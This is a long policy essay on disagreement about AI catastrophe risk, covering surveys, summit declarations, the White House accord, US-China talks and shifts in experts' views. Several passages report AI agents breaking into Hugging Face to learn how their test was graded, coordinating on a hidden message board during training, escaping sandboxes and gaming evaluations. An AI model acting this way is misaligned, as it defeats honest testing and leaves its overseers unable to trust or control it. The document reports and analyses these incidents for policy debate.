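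The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* asked 111 American national security experts, including former senior officials and retired officers, how much risk they would tolerate. The institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that 40% gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. But 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the highest they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI.

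So at least 21% of these experts put the chance below 5% and still considered it at or above the limit they would accept. They are close to the person in the original argument who puts the chance at 2% and wants action. The survey closed before the summer's security incidents, which its lead author thinks would have affected the answers. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, supported the work. These experts also may not be typical of people who advise governments.

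### Which policies can people share?

**A prohibition on superintelligence** is the most demanding option. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would rule out new training runs even at the scale of some models people already use. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, and it could last for decades.

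They admit that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They also suggest that people could support a halt without fearing misalignment, for example to prevent mass unemployment or war. Some might, but a person mainly worried about unemployment can ask for taxes and retraining first.

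People who disagree about the odds can more easily agree on **a conditional slowdown**, because it is meant to end. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when such limits should be relaxed. He expects states that are very worried about AI to accept more inspections and less control over their own affairs, as they did with nuclear weapons. States that expect large benefits will care more about whether the limits are lifted as soon as it is safe.

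Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for going further. He suggests letting countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He would count safety research as progress, as well as better defences against cyberattacks and economic upheaval. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want could therefore help end a slowdown they might not have chosen.

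People who agree to start a slowdown may not agree on when to end it. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide when the risk is low enough, but notes that governments could reject its judgement if they weigh unemployment and rogue AI differently from the council, or are more or less cautious. The parties would then be arguing about the odds again, after they had already slowed down.

Independent audits come closest to the cheap measure in the example. In September, Amodei asked for outside evaluators and a slower pace, according to *Bloomberg* (via Insider.gr). Of the 42 people who answered the Institute for Security and Technology's questions on cybersecurity, 93% favoured mandatory rules. An audit can look for bad security, biased decisions and signs of misalignment at the same time, so people don't have to agree on which matters most. But it reduces the risk only if the auditors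 can recognise a dangerous system and somebody can stop it.

**Resilience** has the widest appeal. Some sceptics even argue that it makes special work on AI takeover unnecessary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out their argument that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, which people already have other reasons to fix, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. The paper says the last step is open to debate, and it looks weak, because good reasons to stop fraud and careless engineering won't necessarily lead anyone to fund research on controlling systems smarter than people.

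**Open models** divide people differently, because they appeal to those who fear a few companies more than they fear the technology.

| Policy | Who could support it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Yudkowsky and Soares; others who think a long delay costs little | Gives up large benefits and needs China and the United States to agree |
| Conditional slowdown | Hinton, Bengio and Russell; Amodei and Altman if rivals slow down too | Nobody knows who should decide when it ends |
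| Independent audits | The same people, and Marcus | LeCun opposes rules on research; Yudkowsky and Soares want far more |
| Resilience | Almost everyone, including Narayanan and Kapoor | Doesn't protect against extinction |
| Open models | LeCun and Zuckerberg | Makes dangerous abilities impossible to take back |

The table pairs people with policies that follow from their arguments, but not everyone has endorsed the policy next to their name. Research is the one area where many of them have already worked together. Academics, AI developers and government representatives contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists the research they broadly agree on.

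### Why someone who expects disaster may still build AI

Scher and colleagues quote Amodei, who runs a company that builds AI, as giving a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. His estimate and his work need not be inconsistent, because a person deciding whether to take part has to consider how much their own choice changes the risk, which may be very little.

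Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks it would rise to 20.01% if she quit and somebody less careful took her job. On these numbers, she should stay even if she considers the whole project reckless. Neel Nanda gives a similar reason for staying at Google DeepMind, that his work reduces the risk. Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. But a thousand people can each reason this way and together build something that each would have preferred nobody to build. They may also overestimate how careless their replacements would be, or forget that skilled people make AI arrive sooner.

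Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing even if all the others stop, so promises are useless unless they are enforced. The companies' own statements describe a less hopeless situation, in which each would like to slow down if it could be sure that the others would. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the tools to provide that assurance. Leo Gao, who signed it and works at OpenAI, compares what is coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thinks survival depends on coordinating to slow down.

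Geoffrey Irving thinks companies exaggerate this problem. Researchers could also try to solve it without waiting for their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that they pledge to pause their work under certain conditions, at some personal risk. If the condition were that enough colleagues at rival labs did the same, nobody would have to stop alone. A researcher who says she keeps working only because of the competition would then have less reason to refuse.

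## What have governments, companies and scientists agreed in writing since the 2023 summit?

People who disagree about the odds of catastrophe have often signed the same statement about AI. A signature is useful evidence because the signer publicly accepts specific wording, but it shows only that they preferred signing to not signing. A missing signature is harder to interpret, since the most and least worried people may both refuse to sign.

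### Two letters and a declaration

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus and Elon Musk. Yann LeCun refused because he rejected the letter's premise, and Eliezer Yudkowsky refused because he thought it asked for too little. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, didn't sign either, and later explained that people in China wouldn't stop just because Americans did. No lab paused, and Musk started xAI the same year.

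Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The organisers deliberately left out remedies. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who hadn't signed the March letter, signed the statement, as did Hinton, Bengio and several prominent Chinese scientists. LeCun signed neither the letter nor the statement.

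That sentence is evidence that the heads of three leading labs thought extinction deserved governments' attention. It is much weaker evidence for the broader claims that later writers have used it to support. Finke cites it to support his assumption that governments negotiating a treaty on AI would treat the danger as comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. Scher and colleagues cite it as evidence of a broad consensus that misaligned AI is a significant threat. But the sentence contains no probability and doesn't mention misalignment, so someone who worries only about terrorists using AI to design a virus could sign it.

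In November 2023, governments used milder words in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They named misuse and problems of control as possible causes, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They didn't mention extinction or estimate how likely such harm was. They also listed fairness, bias and privacy, and called all these issues "critically important", so no government had to say which mattered most.

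The signatories promised little more than to cooperate, study the risks and meet again in 2024. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times in under three pages of commitments and principles. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the result a "shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI", but the consensus was only that both exist.

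A second text followed the next day, about governments and developers working together to test AI models for safety, and far fewer governments took part. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, whereas 28 countries and the EU had agreed to the declaration. China, India and Brazil are not on the list. China may not have refused, because Britain had said beforehand that it might keep China out of some sessions.

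### Severe risk fades from the summit texts

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific language on severe risk so far. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement describing how AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and how a system might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such abilities would become severe risks. China attended the summit but didn't sign the statement.

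Sixteen companies made a stronger promise there, agreeing to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. If they couldn't keep a model below those thresholds, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

However, each company could choose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking its commitments. By July 2026, Z.ai and Mistral still hadn't published full frameworks, and several others had backed away from pausing unilaterally.

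France moved the focus away from safety at its AI Action Summit in February 2025. About sixty countries and international bodies, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, but the risk they singled out for further attention was to the integrity of information. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The American government thought the world was worrying too much about safety, and JD Vance, the vice-president, used his speech to warn against excessive regulation. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address hard questions about national security.

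More than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, signed a declaration at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and was mostly about access to the technology, economic growth and social benefits. AI companies also made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These commitments are sensible, but much weaker than an agreement not to build a dangerous model.

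The New Delhi declaration has far more signatures than the Bletchley Declaration, but the two are about different things, and governments had to accept much less about severe risk to sign the Indian one. The change doesn't show that governments had stopped believing what they signed in 2023. None of them withdrew from the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined it in October 2024. As summit hosts, France and India had a lot of influence over what their guests signed, and they had their own reasons to emphasise investment and development.

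### What scientists could agree on

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. A team of writers drafts the text from published research, and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comments on it. Bengio and the other independent experts then decide what goes in. Governments can't veto the text, so a government's support for the report doesn't mean that it accepts every sentence. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the main United Nations climate reports line by line.

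The first full edition was published in January 2025 and had 96 contributors. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of its panel. Bengio has strong views about the danger, but he also chose people who don't share them. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, as well as Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as normal technology, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its framing.

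They agreed that AI abilities had been rising quickly, that criminals were already using AI for scams and fake sexual images, and that systems gave biased or unreliable answers. They also agreed that developers had no technique that could reliably stop a model from producing unsafe output. There was broad agreement that the systems of the time weren't capable enough to escape human control.

The contributors disagreed about later systems, and the report records three positions on the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it had a modest chance but deserved attention because it would be so severe. Averaging these views into something like "moderate risk" would have hidden the disagreement and perhaps described nobody's opinion.

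The report also describes what Bengio calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt unnecessary measures, but if they wait, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so its contributors didn't have to say which mistake would be worse. People who accept everything in the report can therefore still disagree on that question, which is the subject of Rob Bensinger's complaint about burdens of proof.

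More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They still judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but reported progress in relevant abilities such as working autonomously. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how their test was graded, which supports the finding about loopholes.

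Whether that attack counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The report defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI regained control, so the July attack doesn't meet that definition, though it arguably met the UN panel's looser one. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about the incident and still disagree about whether AI has escaped human control.

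Parts of the second edition are easy to agree with because they rule out so little. For the period up to 2030, the experts considered it plausible that progress would slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically, which Narayanan and Yudkowsky could both accept. The report also doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view on loss of control, so readers can't tell from comparing the two editions whether the contributors' views have moved closer together.

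The American government supported the first edition but declined to back the 2026 one. American researchers continued to contribute, so the decision is stronger evidence about politics in Washington than about the science.

Scientists have found it easier to agree on what to study. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American labs and Chinese universities, met in Singapore. They produced the Singapore Consensus, which divides safety research into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring and controlling those systems once people use them. It focuses on work that rivals benefit from sharing, much as competing aircraft makers cooperate on safety. A second edition followed in 2026.

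### The statement that company leaders didn't sign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and there was "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did people with little else in common, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Soon afterwards, Scher and colleagues put the number of signatories in the tens of thousands.

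Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, did not sign. Neither did Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or LeCun. The first three may still have been worried about extinction but expected a ban to fail. Even so, their absence shows how little the 2023 sentence committed them to.

The short statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, or how an inspector could tell research on superintelligence from research on better chatbots. The condition for lifting the ban is also much stricter than it may look. If "broad scientific consensus" means that even the most worried quarter of AI researchers must be satisfied, the ban could last for decades. People who expected a delay of a few years and people who wanted a permanent halt may both have signed it.

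### The White House accord

By September 2026, the public argument was about AI agents that had already broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but didn't sign, and it isn't clear whether they were asked to.

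The accord is one page long and sets out four layers of oversight:

- Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the process.

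The first of the accord's four layers includes a promise that models won't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signers could all accept this promise despite disagreeing about how severe the risk is. Amodei can regard an agent that breaks out of its sandbox as an early warning of something much worse, and Huang, who calls predictions of an apocalypse nonsense, can regard it as a defective product, but both want to keep it from happening again. The four layers contain nothing about extinction or permanent loss of control.

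The signers also put off the hardest decisions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training a model, so the accord is weaker on this point than what five of the six companies had promised in Seoul, though it is stronger on outside auditing.

People who welcomed the accord disagreed about what it meant. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treats it as proof that companies are taking responsibility. The wording allows both readings because it mentions that the steps might later become law but doesn't commit anyone to passing such a law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

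The accord has since become more concrete. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met officials on 3 December and set dates. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would introduce the controls. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have board committees review compliance by the same day. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But the auditors may start work a month before the companies have settled the minimum standards, and each company could set its standards low enough to meet easily.

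The public can read the accord, but not another voluntary framework, under which the federal government reviews frontier models. Three weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish that framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to the confidential process. Companies may have agreed to more or less in the framework than in the documents they signed publicly.

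### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under Trump and Xi Jinping's trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

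*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for machines far beyond human ability, so the difference matters less than it appears. The two governments agreed to exchange views on "risks and benefits", but the announcements don't specify which risks.

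They don't define an incident either, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have required a call to Beijing if the channel had existed in July. An American official could argue that one American company had harmed another and that China had no need to know, while a Chinese official could reply that agents loose on the internet might have reached Chinese systems next.

Bessent later became more specific about the dialogue's purpose, saying he expected the two sides to share methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. China also wants a wider forum, and its foreign ministry told reporters that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental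 dialogue* (2026). UDN reported that the next round would take place on 27 November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first says they agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover an air-defence system choosing a target in seconds, but the second might not. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general still, with Xi proposing that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

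In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower agreement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It didn't provide for inspections either, but it is clearer what would violate it.

The new contacts haven't made the two governments trust each other much. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both governments may sincerely want AI to stay under human control while thinking that the other is the most likely to lose control of it.

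### How much of the agreement comes from vague wording?

| Text | Who signed | Severity | Firmest promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people; no major lab as a company | Asks whether people should risk losing control of civilisation | None; asks labs to pause for six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of scientists and executives | Extinction | None |
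| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Catastrophic" harm possible | Cooperate and meet again |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | "Intolerable" risks, defined by each company | Don't build a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About sixty countries and bodies, without the US and UK | Little on severe harm | Continue work on transparency |
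| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Tens of thousands of people soon after publication | A danger serious enough to justify a ban | None; asks for a prohibition |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Little on severe harm | Voluntary cooperation |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Hacking, biological and chemical threats | Outside audits and board oversight |

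Vague wording helps attract signatures but doesn't guarantee them. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a sentence about extinction that required nothing of their companies, and didn't sign one that would have stopped part of their work. Yet two important governments refused to sign the Paris statement, which was among the least demanding of these texts. Specific wording doesn't always put signatories off either, since sixteen companies made a plain promise in Seoul not to build models that were too dangerous.

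A stronger similarity between these cases is that signatories would give up little by signing. Nobody can show that a signatory has broken a vague promise, and under the Seoul promise each company set its own limit and faced no penalty for crossing it. A company also gives up little by signing the accord until an auditor can apply a standard that the company didn't write.

Agreements with few obligations can still lead to further cooperation. The Bletchley Declaration required little of its signatories, but the same summit produced a scientific report in which people with views as different as Hinton's and Narayanan's worked from the same evidence. Critics also wanted outside auditing, and six rival companies have now promised it by a particular date. The companies could promise this without agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone, but they will need to agree on much more if an auditor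 ever tells one of them to stop.

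## Have the best-known figures moved closer together since 2023?

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed slower AI development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. This looked like a dramatic change of mind, because no lab had paused when an open letter called for a pause in 2023.

Most of the best-known figures changed their views less than it seemed. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had signed the statement about extinction in May 2023, and Musk had signed the pause letter two months earlier, so all four already took the danger seriously. By late 2026 some of them thought the danger was much closer and were more willing to say that companies should slow down. The best-known people who dismissed the danger in 2023 still dismiss it.

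### What they said then and what they say now

People can sound more alarmed, or want stricter measures, without thinking that a catastrophe has become more likely. The table therefore lists changes in people's estimates separately from changes in their tone.

| Person | 2023 | Late 2026 | Estimate | Tone or preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Left Google to speak freely about the danger | Called a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade "not unreasonable" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
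| Bengio | About 20% for a catastrophe | Co-wrote a paper on an intelligence explosion | No new figure | Unchanged |
| Christiano | 22% for an AI takeover | "High risk" of a takeover within three years | Toward concern | Toward concern |
| Amodei | 10–25% for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Wants to slow down; thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" | Danger closer; no comparable figure | Toward concern |
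| Altman | Called the worst case "lights out for all of us" | "We need to pace the frontier" | Unclear | Toward concern |
| Hassabis | Wanted people to take AI's risks as seriously as climate change | Wants a standards body to test frontier models | Unclear | Toward concern |
| Musk | Signed the pause letter | Expects people to lose control in about ten years | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Criticised the pause letter for its speculative dangers | Say they underestimated the dangers of developing and testing AI | Toward concern about control; no probability | Slightly toward concern |
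| Marcus | Signed the pause letter; asked for safety reviews | Says AI won't kill everyone by 2030; wants strict rules | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zuckerberg | Signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement | Says people overstate the dangers | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| LeCun | Called fears of a takeover "preposterously ridiculous" | Isn't worried "at all" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Huang | Took little part in the argument about extinction | Gives a 0% chance that the world ends by 2030 | No earlier figure | More dismissive |

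Christiano has moved furthest, and his change is the easiest to trace because he has given so many numbers. In spring 2023 he said on a podcast that the chance of doom soon after human-level AI might be as high as 50-50 (Fortune, 2023). In three lectures in November 2026, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. His view of how dangerous AI would be without much precaution has therefore hardly changed.

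Paul Christiano's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have changed a great deal. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. On the same podcast in November 2026, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

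If AI this powerful would lead to a takeover half the time, the 2023 figure implies a 7.5% chance of takeover by 2030, or a little over 1% a year. The 2026 figure implies about 17% in a single year. The comparison is rough because he defined the AI differently each time, but the danger he sees in the coming year has grown by something like a factor of ten.

Christiano warns that nobody has a model or a record of similar events from which to calculate such numbers. In the lectures he gave no overall figure to compare with his 22% from 2023, saying only that the risk remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. But he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Heart disease and cancer each cause very roughly a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so if he meant this literally, a typical listener would have at least a one-in-five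 chance of being killed by AI. In 2023 he had given an 11% chance that most people would die because of a takeover.

Amodei has changed his mind mainly about what to do about AI risk. In January 2026 he still thought that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He also complained that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 sounded like religion or science fiction, but warned that the world was now considerably closer to real danger (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described governments as very slow and wanted rules that went beyond transparency. By September he was arguing that companies must slow down.

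Hinton's view changed a lot just before this record starts. In May 2023 he said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Narayanan and Kapoor are the only sceptics in the table whose view of the danger has clearly shifted, and they still think AI is a normal technology.

### How the alarm spread in 2026

Alarm grew after the labs' own agents carried out break-ins over the summer. In August, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned the details of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and OpenAI noticed it only after the attack.

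On 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI announced that Christiano was joining the board of its non-profit foundation. In a statement quoted at length in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano said the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thought fully automated AI research could produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the field had made in nearly a decade. He was much less sure when that would happen. OpenAI had predicted AI capable of such research within 18 months, but he estimated anywhere from several months to several years, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*.

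Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Saturday, 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that he thought a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

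Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. He said that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

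Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to let in evaluators too. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

They already disagreed about the details. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need government help, because competition law limits what rivals may agree to. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman said a day later that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators, but he also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster and didn't want a handful of companies in control.

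That month Hinton and Bengio also published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, a very rapid improvement in AI driven by AI itself. Their co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the more than 20 authors wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Academic critics and senior people at rival labs rarely sign the same forecast. But the forecast is about automating research, so a reader can accept it and still expect people to keep control of AI.

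### The people who weren't persuaded

Jensen Huang, who has called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense", argued against them in several interviews that September. BOL News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pushes back on AI doomsday claims* quotes him as telling CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that such predictions were "not grounded in science". The summary of a *Fortune* article by Hong (2026), *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, reports this as a 0% chance of "AI doomsday" and leaves out the date. The date matters because Hinton was talking about a whole decade, and because Marcus agrees with Huang about 2030 but wants much stricter rules than he does.

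Two days after that article, Huang said that predictions of doom "are hurtful", according to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026). He doesn't claim that AI is free of risk. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*, he wants companies to build AI as fast as they can without compromising safety, and thinks existing laws on product liability and cybersecurity already apply to them. Relying on those laws is reasonable for faulty products, but weaker against the outcome Hinton fears, because nobody could sue after a permanent loss of control. Science hasn't established a probability of either exactly zero or 10%.

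LeCun also rejected the alarm, in more personal terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that he called Amodei "deluded" and effective altruism "super toxic". On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that he opposed slowing development. One of his reasons, Park reports, was that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This addresses worries about what a chatbot tells people better than worries about what an agent does. Christiano says that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he doesn't think anyone can yet rely on the available fixes.

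Donald Trump dismissed concerns about AI's dangers as a "hoax" on 14 September, in a phone call to Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China was not keen either, and Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

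Trump's actions were milder than his words. By the end of September he had signed the White House accord on oversight and agreed with Xi Jinping on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither step required him to slow AI down or to believe that it could end humanity.

### Did new evidence change their minds?

If evidence explains the shift, the people who moved should cite reasons that didn't exist in 2023, and they should include some who had nothing to gain by moving. Both happened to some extent. Amodei and Christiano each pointed to the July attack and to AI's growing role in AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose reputations rest on a calmer view, admitted that the incidents had shown that some of their assumptions were wrong.

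Amodei says he didn't want to slow down earlier because nobody could have used the extra time well in 2023, when models weren't capable of much deception or of acting coherently in the world. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

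This makes sense for technical research, but not for the rest of his plan. Governments could have used a delay in 2023 to write laws, train auditors and talk to China, none of which needed more capable models. Amodei now says society needs more time to decide how to use AI.

The incidents don't settle the matter, because people on both sides can explain them. The attack didn't surprise LeCun, who thinks that agents in badly built sandboxes will get out. Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that they didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. But a sceptic would say that those exceptions are what separates a security failure from a takeover. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which criticises apocalyptic thinking, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition,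 but accepts that software can do terrible damage without volition.

Events could test Amodei's fear about the internet better than they have tested most claims in this debate. If no group of agents comes close to being able to build such a botnet by September 2027, he will have been wrong about how fast the danger was growing. Precautions would complicate that result, since he could fairly say that they had worked. If agents did build a botnet that size, LeCun would find it much harder to blame a leaky sandbox.

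### Did money or politics change them?

A slowdown mostly benefits whoever is ahead. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If self-interest explained the endorsements, those two companies would want to slow down and the companies behind them would object. Zuckerberg fits this pattern, since he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Musk and Hassabis fit it less well, because both run labs that would like to catch up.

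Each of them may have had another motive. Hassabis had proposed his own standards body in July, and Amodei's essay gave him a chance to promote it. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. But Musk had also asked for a pause in March 2023, long before Anthropic was his customer, so that deal isn't needed to explain his support. He was already setting up xAI then, though, and a pause by the leading labs would have helped it catch up.

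Altman probably gave up very little by deciding not to take OpenAI public in 2026. He told *Fortune* on the day of the essay that a listing that year would be "ill-advised" given concerns about safety, but his finance chief had told staff a month earlier that the company might list in 2027 at the earliest.

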